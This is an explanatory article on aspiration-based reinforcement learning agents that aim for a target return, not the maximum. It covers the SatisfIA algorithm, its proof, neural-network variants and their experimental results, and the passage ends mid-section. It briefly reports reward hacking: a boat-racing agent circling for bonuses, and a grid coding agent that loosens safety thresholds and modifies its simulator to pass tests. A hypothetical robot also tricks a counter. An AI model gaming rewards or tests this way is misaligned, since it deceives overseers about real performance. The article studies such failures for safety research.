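# Scaling aspiration-based agents from gridworlds to deep reinforcement learning

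## Aspiration-based agents and what their guarantee assumes

An aspiration-based agent is an artificial agent whose task is to bring the expected total of some measured quantity to a given value or into a given range, called its aspiration or target. The expected total is the average over many repetitions. Most artificial agents that learn from experience have the task of making such a total as large as possible instead. The most fully worked-out design for an aspiration-based agent comes from SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads with a team of about 15 volunteers.

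The project has proved that, in small environments that the agent fully understands, its agent meets any achievable target on average. Practical agents work in large, partly hidden environments that they know only from experience, and they rely on neural networks whose estimates are never quite right. How much of the guarantee still holds under these conditions is an open question, and no large-scale demonstration seems to exist.

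A target can cover several quantities at once. *SatisfIA – AI that satisfies without overdoing it*, the project's proposal for the volunteer research programme AI Safety Camp, describes a robot butler that should make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, in at most ten minutes, for at most one dollar, and succeed with at least 95% probability. The usual instruction would be to make as much tea as possible, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

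### Values, and how agents learn them

The method borrows its concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and observing the results. The field's standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions open to the agent, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Each step also brings a numerical reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. An episode runs from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state, where the process ends.

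The return is the total reward over an episode. Often later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds only 0.86 to the return. In tasks of known length, γ can be 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so the return varies from one episode to the next. Its average under a given policy, counted from state s onward, is the state's value V(s). The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

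Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ r + γV(s′) ]

An agent that knows all the probabilities, and whose states are few enough to list in a table, can compute these values exactly by backward induction. It starts at the terminal states, whose value is zero, and works back one step at a time.

Without the probabilities, the agent has to learn the values from experience. The classic method is Q-learning. The agent fills a table with arbitrary entries, acts, and after each step corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

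Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which combines the reward just received with the highest entry for the next state. The learning rate α is the fraction of this gap that the agent closes. Suppose the old entry is 4, the reward is 1, the highest entry for the next state is 5, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The fresh estimate is then 1 + 5 = 6, so the gap is 2 and the entry moves from 4 to 4.2. Dumas (2023) recalls in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* that, under certain conditions on the learning rate, the table converges to the values of the best possible policy.

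Tables quickly become impractical as the number of states grows. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible forms, and an agent that observes its environment through such pictures will almost never see the same one twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable parameters that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. In the best-known version, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate and a fresh estimate of the kind that Q-learning uses.

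Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, whereas each parameter in a network affects the estimates for many states. This lets the network give a sensible estimate for a picture it has never received, but it also means that correcting one estimate can spoil another. Once a network replaces the table, the table's convergence proof no longer applies, and the values become approximations of unknown quality.

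### Why some researchers avoid maximization

All these methods were developed to maximize reward, but the reward is usually a stand-in for what the designers care about. Dumas shows a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to go in circles collecting bonuses instead of racing. SatisfIA appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure may track the real aim well over the ordinary range but diverge from it at the extreme, where a capable maximizer ends up.

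In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a formal version of this worry. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a stand-in for the designer's true preferences. Under their conditions, unless the stand-in contains an impractically large amount of information about those preferences, the agent does worse than one that acts with no knowledge at all. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then modifies the simulator.

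The theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is, or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about how good the others are. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a different remedy, weaker optimization, in which the policy stays close to a harmless default, and they do not study targets. Their result therefore supports the motive behind SatisfIA much more than its method.

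In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, an older alternative to maximizing. A satisficing agent searches until it finds an option that is good enough. Dumas points out that this does not rule out maximizing, because the maximum is also good enough. An aspiration-based agent must neither fall short of its target nor exceed it. If it is sent to bring ten apples on average, an average of twelve is a failure.

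A reader commenting on Dumas's post *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) worried, roughly, that a powerful agent would go to absurd lengths to make sure of getting exactly ten. The reply was that the agent looks for a policy whose average return is ten, and its goal does not include the probability of any particular result, such as a single episode ending at exactly ten.

A moderate target alone is no protection, since an agent can reach a moderate average through extreme actions. It could toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize throughout. An agent controlling the global temperature would then cause either a runaway greenhouse effect or an ice age. The algorithm therefore has to meet the target while still allowing ordinary actions along the way.

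### The algorithm step by step

In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) start with an agent that already has a world model, meaning a model of how states and rewards follow from its actions. They call the reward "Delta" and the return "Total" because the measured quantity might be something like temperature or a client's body mass, where more is not better. The usual terms still work as long as "reward" means any change in the measured quantity, good or bad.

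At the start of an episode the agent uses backward induction twice, once for the policy that would maximize the expected return and once for the policy that would minimize it:

Vmax(s) = largest Qmax(s, a) over all actions, where Qmax(s, a) = average of [ r + Vmax(s′) ]

Vmin(s) = smallest Qmin(s, a) over all actions, where Qmin(s, a) = average of [ r + Vmin(s′) ]

The range from Vmin(s) to Vmax(s) is the state's feasibility interval. It contains exactly the expected returns that policies can achieve from that state. The range from Qmin(s, a) to Qmax(s, a) is the action's feasibility interval. The maximizing and minimizing policies are called reference policies because they serve only to mark the ends of these intervals.

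The agent then carries its target along through the episode. The expected return it currently aims for in a state is its state-aspiration, written E(s), and the one it assigns to an action is an action-aspiration, E(s, a). In each state it goes through six steps:

1. For every action, it sets the action-aspiration to the point of the action's feasibility interval that lies closest to the state-aspiration. If the state-aspiration already lies inside the interval, it stays as it is. Otherwise the agent clips it to the nearer end.
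2. It picks two candidate actions: an under-achieving action a⁻, whose action-aspiration is at or below the state-aspiration, and an over-achieving action a⁺, whose action-aspiration is at or above it.
3. It computes the probability p = (E(s) − E(s, a⁻)) / (E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻)).
4. It selects a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ otherwise.
5. It carries out the selected action and observes the next state s′.
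6. It computes how far up the action's feasibility interval the action-aspiration lay, λ = (E(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)) / (Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)), and takes the same relative position in the next state's interval: E(s′) = Vmin(s′) + λ (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)).

Two suitable candidates always exist. The interval of the maximizing policy's action reaches up to Vmax(s), so clipping cannot push its action-aspiration below E(s). Similarly, the interval of the minimizing policy's action reaches down to Vmin(s), so clipping cannot push its action-aspiration above E(s). If the two action-aspirations are equal, the fraction in step 3 is zero divided by zero, and the agent may use any probability, by convention one half.

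Step 6 turns the current target into the next one using a rule called rescaling. Any rule that does this is called aspiration propagation. In step 2, the agent can use any pair of candidates with one on each side of the target, so it can choose them at random, or prefer actions that change little in the world, without giving up the target. Heitzig and colleagues base their hopes for safety on this freedom.

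### Buying apples

The same post gives a small example of a robot at home whose goal is to get apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, which always succeeds, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

Backward induction begins at the market, where the feasibility interval is [3, 6]. Walking always leads to the market, so it has the same interval. The interval for public transport is [2, 4], since 2/3 × 3 = 2 and 2/3 × 6 = 4. At home, before any decision, every value from 0 to 6 is achievable.

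| Action at home | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration, target 2.5 | Action-aspiration, target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | [3, 6] | 3 | 3.5 |
| Public transport | [2, 4] | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay at home | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |

If the target is 2.5 apples and the robot picks staying at home and walking as its candidates, it walks with probability (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6. When it walks, it arrives with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack, so it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

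Suppose the robot instead picks staying at home and public transport. The action-aspiration of public transport equals the target, so p is 1 and the robot sets off for the bus. That target, 2.5, is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so λ = 0.25. If the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. There it repeats the same steps and buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. If the bus is late, the aspiration drops to 0, the only value still possible. Over many trips the robot averages 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

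Both choices of candidates meet the target, but their results differ. In the version with walking, the robot brings home three apples five times out of six and never more. In the version with public transport, it brings home nothing a third of the time, three apples half the time, and six apples one time in six. The guarantee covers only the average. Heitzig and colleagues find this tolerable for a recurring errand. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants about five in reserve can set each week's target to 21 plus whatever the reserve lacks, and good and bad weeks should roughly cancel out. The guarantee is much weaker for a task that comes up only once.

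A target of 3.5 lies inside the intervals of both walking and public transport. With these two as candidates, the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If it walks, it arrives with an aspiration of 3.5. If it takes the bus and gets there, λ is 0.75 and the aspiration is 5.25, which again averages to the target, since 2/3 × 5.25 = 3.5.

The robot rescales its aspiration instead of subtracting each reward it receives, because subtraction, a rule known as the hard update, can miss the target. In the apple example, the target is 2.5 and the bus ride yields no apples, so under the hard update the robot would arrive at the market still aiming for 2.5. The least it can buy there is three apples, and three apples on two trips out of three average 2, because the hard update ignores the trips on which the bus is late. Dumas gives an example of the opposite error, in which an agent with a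 target of 10 averages 12.5. Rescaling avoids both errors because the intervals already account for the rewards and the risks. Moving from the action's interval to the next state's interval removes the reward just received and makes up for good or bad luck.

Heitzig and colleagues use clipping in step 1 because it avoids needless randomness. The alternative is to give the aspiration the same relative position in each action's interval as it has in the state's interval, which would keep it further from the ends. Consider an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one. If it keeps the relative position, it buys an apple with probability 1/2 each day and finishes with zero, one or two apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With clipping, it gets one apple for certain. However, when an action's interval lies wholly above or below the target, clipping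 puts the aspiration at the very end of that interval, and from then on the agent behaves like a minimizer or a maximizer. For example, the robot that walks to the market with an aspiration of 3 minimizes apples for the rest of that trip. Reference policies more moderate than the two extremes would soften this effect but narrow the range of targets.

### Why the average comes out right

The theorem states that the expected return equals the target if the world model predicts transitions correctly and the starting target lies in the starting state's feasibility interval. The proof is by induction backwards from the end of the episode. At a terminal state the interval is the single point 0, the aspiration is 0, and the agent receives nothing further, so the claim holds there. The induction needs a last step to start from, so the proof assumes a finite, acyclic environment, meaning one with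 finitely many states in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Including the time in the description of a state makes every task with a fixed number of steps acyclic, because standing on the same square at step 3 and at step 7 then counts as being in two different states. Heitzig and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended to cycles and unlimited horizons with some technical effort, but they do not do this.

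Now assume that the claim holds for all states that can follow the present one, and consider an action with action-aspiration E(s, a). Its expected return is

average of [ r + Vmin(s′) + λ (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)) ]

Since λ is the same number whichever next state occurs, it can move outside the average, and the expression becomes

Qmin(s, a) + λ (Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)) = E(s, a)

These two lines depend on three assumptions. First, the agent must know the exact transition probabilities and expected rewards, because the average in the upper line is the one the real environment produces, while the agent computed Qmin and Qmax from its model. Second, the ends of the action's interval must equal the average of the reward plus the ends of the next states' intervals. The proof does not require those ends to be the true maximum and minimum, and Dumas had already shown in 2023 that rescaling works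 with other bounds that satisfy this relation. Third, the agent must observe the state, because in step 6 it looks up Vmin and Vmax for the state it has reached.

In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door in front of it but could be in any of several places that look the same. The standard remedy is to replace the state with a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. In principle, the agent can then plan over beliefs as it would over states, but Murphy calls computing exact beliefs and the best policy for them "wildly intractable".

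The agent takes a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ with probability 1 − p, so its expected return from state s is (1 − p) E(s, a⁻) + p E(s, a⁺). In step 3, the agent chose p so that this sum equals E(s). The claim therefore holds for s and, by induction, for every earlier state back to the start of the episode.

### Several quantities at once

With d measured quantities instead of one, the return is a list of d numbers, and the achievable averages fill a convex body in d-dimensional space, the feasibility set, which can have a great many corners. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces this body with a simplex inside it. A simplex is the solid with the fewest possible corners, d + 1, so it is the familiar interval for one quantity, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the expected return of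 one reference policy. The relative position λ becomes a mixture of corners. A point that is 50% one corner, 30% another and 20% a third before a step keeps those proportions after it. The target is also a convex set, for instance all combinations of ten apples and oranges that cost at most one euro apiece. The agent shifts a copy of this set into the simplex of each candidate action, shrinks it where it does not fit, and mixes up to d + 2 candidates so that the average stays inside the original set.

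Given the reference policies, the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Each decision then takes time proportional to the number of actions and polynomial in the number of quantities, regardless of the number of states. Dima and colleagues have not proven a bound on the number of attempts needed to find suitable reference policies, but they conjecture that it grows in proportion to d. In 1,000 random environments for each d from one to eight, the average stayed below 2d + 1.

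The demonstration uses a 5-by-5 grid, on which the agent starts in the middle and makes ten moves. Each square carries two random numbers, which the agent collects on entering, and its target is a small region in the plane of the two totals. In the recorded episode, the aspiration shrank smoothly to a point inside the original region. A single episode illustrates the mechanics but not the average outcome, which the proof covers for a known environment. Scale is the more serious limit, since 25 squares, ten time steps and five actions make at most 1,250 state-action pairs. Computing time that grows in proportion to the number of pairs works well for such a grid but is impractical for an agent that takes camera images as input.

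### From learning to planning

SatisfIA began with learning in 2023, when Dumas, then an intern under Heitzig, adapted Q-learning and DQN to aim for a target. The results were promising in the simplest environments but unstable elsewhere. The team found that its difficulties came more from the learning algorithms than from the policies it wanted to study. Heitzig then switched to planning with a given world model, which worked much better and led to the 2024 algorithm and proof. The plan was to settle the decision rule first, assuming a good model exists, and return to learning later.

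Step 6 shows why this happens. Rescaling does arithmetic on the estimates, so it needs calibrated values, ones that are right in size as well as in order. A maximizer needs only the order to be right, so it chooses correctly even if all its estimates are far too low. Suppose the apple robot's estimates are all half of what they should be. A maximizing robot still walks to the market and buys two packs, as it should. A robot with a target of 2.5 assigns walking an interval of [1.5, 3] and may well set off on foot. At the market it then buys two packs with probability 2/3, bringing home an average of five apples, twice its target.

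## Learning the range of achievable returns with neural networks

An agent without a world model has to learn the ends of its feasibility intervals from experience. In deep reinforcement learning, it does this with critics, neural networks that predict the expected return from a state or after an action. In the 2023 internship, Dumas tried three arrangements of critics. Anyone who now wants to adapt the planning algorithm to learning will also have to decide how many critics to train, what each one should predict, and whether to train them together or separately.

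All three arrangements modify DQN. A DQN agent mostly follows its current policy but takes a random action with a small probability that shrinks during training. It stores every step in a memory, and the training procedure draws random batches from that memory. The fresh estimates come from a second copy of the network, which the procedure updates only occasionally because learning would be unstable if the estimates changed with every correction.

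### One critic and a fixed relative position

The simplest arrangement, LRA-DQN, has one critic and no target at all. LRA stands for "local relative aspiration", a number λ between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance. Let low(s) and high(s) be the lowest and highest values of Q(s, a) over all actions in state s. In every state, the agent chooses its action so that

average of Q(s, a) = low(s) + λ [ high(s) − low(s) ]

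If no single action has this value, the agent mixes the nearest action below it with the nearest one above. The critic learns as in DQN, except that the fresh estimate y uses the same relative position where DQN uses the maximum:

y = r + γ ( low(s′) + λ [ high(s′) − low(s′) ] )

With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes the return. Another intern proved that the tabular version converges for every λ.

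A designer cannot tell from λ alone what return to expect. In Dumas's example, the agent first chooses between getting nothing and moving to a second state, where it can collect either 0 or 20. Its average return in the second state is 20λ. At the start, its options are therefore worth 0 and 20λ, and it aims for a fraction λ of the way between them, so its overall average return is 20λ². If the designer sets λ to one half hoping for an average return of 10, the agent gets 5.

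The gap widens with the number of decisions. If the agent must make ten such choices to reach the 20, the average is 20λ¹⁰, and even λ = 0.9 yields only about 7. λ works as hoped in tasks where actions affect the rewards but not the next state, since the average return then rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum as λ goes from 0 to 1. The return for a given λ therefore depends on the structure of the environment, and the designer cannot know that return without measuring it. Dumas also raises the safety concern that, although any λ below 1 rules out full maximization, the agent may still come close enough to exploit a flawed reward.

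### Three critics trained together

To aim for a return that the designer names, the agent needs a target for the whole episode and a rule for aspiration propagation. The hard update is the cheapest rule, since it needs no bounds:

E(s′) = ( E(s) − r ) / γ

In Dumas's counterexample, γ = 1 and the target is 10. The agent's first action gives a reward of 15 or 1 with equal probability. After 15, the aspiration is −5, which is out of reach, and the episode ends with a return of 15. After 1, the aspiration is 9, and the agent takes an action worth exactly 9, for a return of 10. The average return is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to finish with 5 in the episodes that start with a reward of 1, but the hard update targets 10 in every episode separately, so it cannot offset a high return in one episode with a low return in another.

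This failure occurs only when the agent cannot correct for luck within the same episode. The hard update can do very well if the environment is deterministic or if enough steps remain to correct for good and bad luck.

AR-DQN, named after aspiration rescaling, was Dumas's first attempt to rescale with neural networks. It trains three critics. Q estimates the return of the agent's own policy. Qhigh estimates the return if the agent takes action a, then the action with the highest estimate in the next state, and then goes back to its own policy. Qlow is the same with the lowest estimate. Their fresh estimates are:

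for Q: y = r + γ ( low(s′) + λ′ [ high(s′) − low(s′) ] )

for Qhigh: y = r + γ high(s′)

for Qlow: y = r + γ low(s′)

After each action, the agent rescales its aspiration as in the planning algorithm, except that λ is the relative position of Q(s, a) between Qlow(s, a) and Qhigh(s, a), and the next state's interval runs from low(s′) to high(s′). The λ′ in the formula for Q is a blend of this λ and the previous one, set by a parameter μ. The blending is meant to keep the agent from swinging between near-maximizing and near-minimizing.

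Both low(s′) and high(s′) come from Q, but Qhigh(s, a) is an average over all the states that could follow. An agent that does not know their probabilities has to learn that average separately. The resulting bounds are narrower than the planning algorithm's because they allow for only one step of maximizing or minimizing.

AR-DQN's weakness is that its parts depend on one another. All three critics learn from Q, Q depends on λ, and λ depends on all three critics, as does the policy that collects the data. The replay memory also goes out of date, because it stores each λ as the critics computed it at the time.

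Dumas found that the trouble began early in training, when the estimates were still far too small. Suppose the target is 10 and the best action is really worth 20, but the critic puts it at 6. The agent takes this action as the closest available. Rescaling then starts from the estimate of 6, and the missing 4 drops out of the aspiration for good. By the time the estimates have improved, the agent hardly explores any more, and it remains stuck with a policy that misses the target. Dumas's remedy was to carry the shortfall forward:

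E(s′) = ( E(s) − Q(s, a) ) / γ + the rescaled aspiration

In the example, the next aspiration now includes the missing 4. This removed the pessimism, but estimates that are too small now make the agent maximize. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a training run of this kind, in which the agent began each episode with maximizing actions and overshot, whatever the target. Later in training, it began to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, and the average return fell.

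To see which rule works better, Dumas put both into one formula with a mixing parameter ρ:

E(s′) = E(s)/γ + (1 − ρ) ( −r/γ ) + ρ ( −Q(s, a)/γ + the rescaled aspiration )

At ρ = 0 this is the hard update. At ρ = 1 it is the corrected form of rescaling, which on average gives the same result as plain rescaling. The hard update subtracts a reward the agent actually received, whereas rescaling subtracts one estimate and adds another.

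### Two critics trained apart

LRAR-DQN, from the end of the internship, breaks this circle by taking its bounds from policies other than the agent's own. It trains two LRA-DQN agents separately, one with a low relative position λ⁻ and one with a higher λ⁺. Their critics Q⁻ and Q⁺ supply the bounds. For the upper one,

V⁺(s) = low⁺(s) + λ⁺ [ high⁺(s) − low⁺(s) ], and Q⁺(s, a) learns from y = r + γV⁺(s′)

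where low⁺ and high⁺ are the lowest and highest values of Q⁺ in the state. The lower bound works in the same way with λ⁻.

Clipping and rescaling then work as in the planning algorithm, using the interval from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a) for the action and the interval from V⁻(s′) to V⁺(s′) for the next state. The agent's own policy needs no critic, because the expected return of an action is the clipped aspiration.

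The bounds would be the true feasibility interval if λ⁻ = 0, λ⁺ = 1 and exact values replaced the two networks. Each critic trains with a fixed λ, so its learning does not depend on the other critic or on the target. The designer can change the target without retraining, whereas Dumas had to retrain AR-DQN for each new target.

### Results in three small environments

Dumas built the agents on Stable Baselines 3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, with its default small network. The code is public, and his project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, lists it. He used three environments and scaled their rewards so that the best policy's return is 1:

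- In the iterated bandit, the agent chooses among several slot-machine arms for a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays a fixed amount plus random noise, and the agent observes only how many rounds it has played.
- In the boat-racing gridworld, the agent gets 3 points whenever it lands on an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and loses 1 point for any other move. Circling the track is one of the best strategies.
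- In the empty grid, the agent turns and walks through a bare room to a goal in the far corner. On arrival it gets 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and if it never arrives it gets nothing.

Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 100 evaluations per run.

LRA-DQN behaved as the theory suggests. In the bandit, where an action's only effect on the state is to advance the round, the return rose linearly with λ. The curve looked quadratic in both the boat race and the empty grid, but in the empty grid it was very noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should have done best. Ordinary DQN was also unstable in the empty grid, and Dumas had no time to tune it.

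For AR-DQN, Dumas trained agents for ten targets at each combination of ρ and μ and measured how far their average returns were from the targets. A small ρ, which is close to the hard update, was crucial for good performance. The smoothing parameter μ had no clear effect.

In the bandit and the boat race, LRAR-DQN's two bounding agents had already settled on their final policies after 100,000 training steps, but their critics still underestimated the returns. Hard updates worked better than rescaling at this stage. After a million steps, the results with hard updates were unchanged and rescaling had caught up.

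The extra 900,000 steps changed the bounding agents' estimates but not their behavior, which fits Dumas's explanation that critics' estimates must have the right magnitude before rescaling can work. Other things may also have improved during those steps, so this is not a clean test. In environments this small, one could compute the exact values, give them to the rescaling rule and check whether the errors vanish. The project's successful switch to planning was roughly such a test.

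These results do not show that hard updates are the better rule, because none of the three environments resembles the counterexample with the target of 10. In the bandit, the agent can make up for a lucky payout in the next round, and in the two gridworlds, as Dumas describes them, only the agent's own choices are random. The experiments therefore measured the drawback of rescaling, its need for accurate critics, in environments where its benefit could hardly appear. An environment with one large, irreversible random outcome would have been a fairer comparison.

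In the empty grid, LRAR-DQN did poorly. Dumas suspects that the two bounding agents visited different parts of the room. The lower one mostly learned to stay in the top-left corner, while the upper one learned to head for the exit. A target between the two bounds would then lead the agent to places where at least one of the critics had little training. Dumas did not test this explanation, but he proposed continuing to train both critics on the states that the combined agent visits, which would test it and might also solve the problem. Alternatively, DQN itself may have been unstable in this environment, which could have left the bounding critics inaccurate everywhere.

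These results come from one intern's first reinforcement learning project, which used three toy environments and little tuning. They show that the two-critic arrangement can work when training is long enough, but they provide little evidence about how often it would.

### What came after 2023

Dima and colleagues return to learning briefly at the end of their 2024 paper. They expect that deep reinforcement learning could approximate the reference policies and their values in environments too complex for planning, for example with expected SARSA. This relative of Q-learning updates its estimates using the average value of the next action under the policy, instead of the maximum. They write that preliminary numerical experiments suggest this is viable for a single quantity, but they give no figures or reference. They probably mean the 2023 experiments. If so, the bandit and the boat race after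 a million steps support the claim, and the empty grid is a counterexample.

For several quantities, they compare the likely number of learning passes with that of an earlier method, which learns a policy whose average returns lie in a given convex set. The number of passes that method needs may grow with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error can take four times as many passes. Finding reference policies might take far fewer passes, if their conjecture about the number of attempts holds. The comparison doesn't address how accurate each pass would be. Some of the safety criteria for choosing among actions would also require the agent to learn the transition probabilities.

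The project seems to have produced no further deep-learning results. A later code library from SatisfIA contains an agent that rescales its aspirations in gridworlds and weighs many safety criteria, but the library's documentation doesn't mention neural networks.

The best evidence that a deep network can aim for a requested return comes from outside the project. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, built an agent called DηN (pronounced "din") at Google DeepMind. It keeps a running number called the stock, which starts at minus the requested return and changes after every reward:

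c′ = ( c + r ) / γ

The stock's update is the hard update with the sign flipped. The network takes the stock and the picture of the environment as inputs, and estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. The agent then picks the action that minimizes the expected distance between the final return and the requested return.

In a deterministic 4-by-4 gridworld, requests between −8 and 7 led to average returns within 0.15 of the request. The team then turned to the Atari game Pong, in which the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, with later points discounted. A single trained agent handled all the requests, and the averages cover 12 training runs:

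| Requested return | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

These results depended on a trick that Ávila Pires and colleagues call stock editing. The ball and the opponent move in the same way whatever return the agent is aiming for, so a recorded step is valid experience for every request. Before each update, the training procedure replaced the recorded stocks with random ones. Without stock editing, the team could not reproduce the results. They suspect that the request for 4 failed because the data contained too little play useful for such high returns. Dumas made a similar guess about the empty grid, that training had not covered the situations the final agent would face.

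DηN solves a slightly different problem, though. It trains the agent to end each episode close to the request, which may not give the right average. In Dumas's counterexample, the agent's average distance from the target is 2.5 if it finishes the less lucky episodes at 10, and 5 if it finishes them at 5. DηN should therefore choose 10 and average 12.5, as the hard update does. It also has no separate estimate of the achievable range, so it has no built-in way to warn the user that a request of 4 is too high. Bounding critics could provide such a warning if they are accurate.

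The Pong experiment also shows a problem that affects any target for a discounted return. DQN-type agents cope badly with γ = 1, so the team used 0.997. At 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds then counts for only 0.32, and one scored after a minute for 0.07. Late in the game, the agent can no longer correct a deviation from its target, because its actions barely change the discounted return. The team avoided the problem by shortening the episodes from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, but this does not solve it for long tasks.

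### The maximizer inside the agent

The method is supposed to avoid maximization but begins by training a maximizer, which is odd, especially given the project's own principles. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary by the SatisfIA team, adopts the working hypothesis that a highly capable AI must never aim to maximize a function of the state of the world. It defines a maximizer as an agent that searches for the action with the highest expected value and then takes it.

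By this definition the planning agent mostly avoids maximizing, since it carries out the maximizing policy only when its aspiration reaches the top of an interval. This is less true of a learning agent. Dumas's bounding agents learned their values by acting, and with λ⁺ = 1 the upper one is an ordinary DQN agent, which seeks out the highest reward during training and remains a working maximizer afterwards. The lower one, with λ⁻ = 0, is a working minimizer, which is no safer for a quantity like temperature. In a gridworld this is harmless, but in a real system the training itself could be dangerous. The problem grows when there are several quantities, because in the version that *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches, every reference policy maximizes some weighted combination of them.

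Even if the training is harmless, the maximizer's estimates can make the final agent behave badly. Suppose the apple robot sets out and is equally likely to reach either of two markets. At both, it can buy one or two packs of three apples, but at the second it can also trick the counter into registering 1,000 apples. The feasibility intervals are [3, 6] and [3, 1000], so the interval for setting out is their average, [3, 503]. The target is 6, which the robot could meet honestly by buying two packs at either market.

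Rescaling gives λ = (6 − 3) / (503 − 3) = 0.006. At the honest market the robot's new aspiration is 3.018, so it nearly always buys a single pack. At the other market the aspiration is 8.982, which is more than any honest purchase yields, so the robot sometimes has to trick the counter. If it buys two packs the rest of the time, it tricks the counter on about three visits in a thousand. The registered average is 6, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot brings home only about 4.5 real apples on average. The exploit inflated the upper bound, so rescaling shifted effort away from the honest market even though the target was moderate.

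The upper bound does not have to come from a maximizer, as LRAR-DQN illustrates. Dima and colleagues likewise allow any set of memoryless reference policies, as long as the simplex they span overlaps the target. If the robot's upper reference policy never tricks the counter, both markets have the interval [3, 6], λ is 1, and the robot buys two packs in either market. A reader of *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* summed up the approach as mixing policies from a "mostly safe" distribution, and one of the post's authors agreed.

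How much this helps depends on what makes the reference policy mild. Dumas implemented LRA-DQN with λ⁺ below 1, which offers little protection against a large exploit. With λ⁺ = 0.9, the upper bound at the second market is still 3 + 0.9 × 997, or about 900 apples. The bound grows with the size of the exploit because the rule takes a fixed fraction of the highest estimate. A reference policy that imitates people would do better, as long as those people do not trick the counter.

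*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which also deals with agents that aim for a requested return, offers another possibility. It defines an action's value by the best continuation among those actions whose values the agent can estimate reliably. An upper bound defined this way would exclude exploits that exist only in a network's guesses about untried actions, but it would keep exploits that the agent has tried often enough to know well.

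Milder reference policies narrow the range of achievable returns, and can do so sharply. If the original apple robot, with its single market, uses LRA policies with λ⁻ = 0.25 and λ⁺ = 0.75 as its reference policies, the interval at the market shrinks from [3, 6] to [3.75, 5.25]. At home it shrinks from [0, 6] to roughly [0.94, 3.94], because the robot applies each fraction once at home and again at the market. When a target lies outside these bounds, the agent gets only as close as they permit, so a household that asks this robot for six apples will receive fewer than four on average. Over ten decisions of the kind in Dumas's first example, an agent with λ⁺ = 0.9 can reach only about a third of the maximum.

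An imitation policy does not lose range in this compounding way, but its bound reaches only what the imitated people achieve on average, which would be enough for many tasks. It is harder for the designer to find reference policies that avoid an exploit nobody has noticed yet. The proof does not help with this, because it also holds for reference policies that use the exploit.

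## How estimation errors turn into missed targets

A learning agent can only estimate the values of its reference policies, using critics that are never exact. SatisfIA's publications treat this as a detail. The algorithm in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* begins with an instruction to "compute (or learn)" the value functions, and Dima and colleagues write in a footnote that their version can be adapted to learning straightforwardly. A programmer can carry the procedure over line by line, but the guarantee does not carry over because its proof assumes exact values. One can, however, calculate how much of the guarantee is lost.

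### Order and size

Suppose an agent chooses once between two slot-machine arms. One pays 0 and the other pays 1, but the agent estimates that they pay 0 and 0.8. A maximizer pulls the better arm, just as it would with exact estimates. An agent with a target of 0.5 mixes the arms so that the estimated average is 0.5, so it pulls the better arm with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Since that arm pays 1, the agent averages 0.625, which is 25% above its target.

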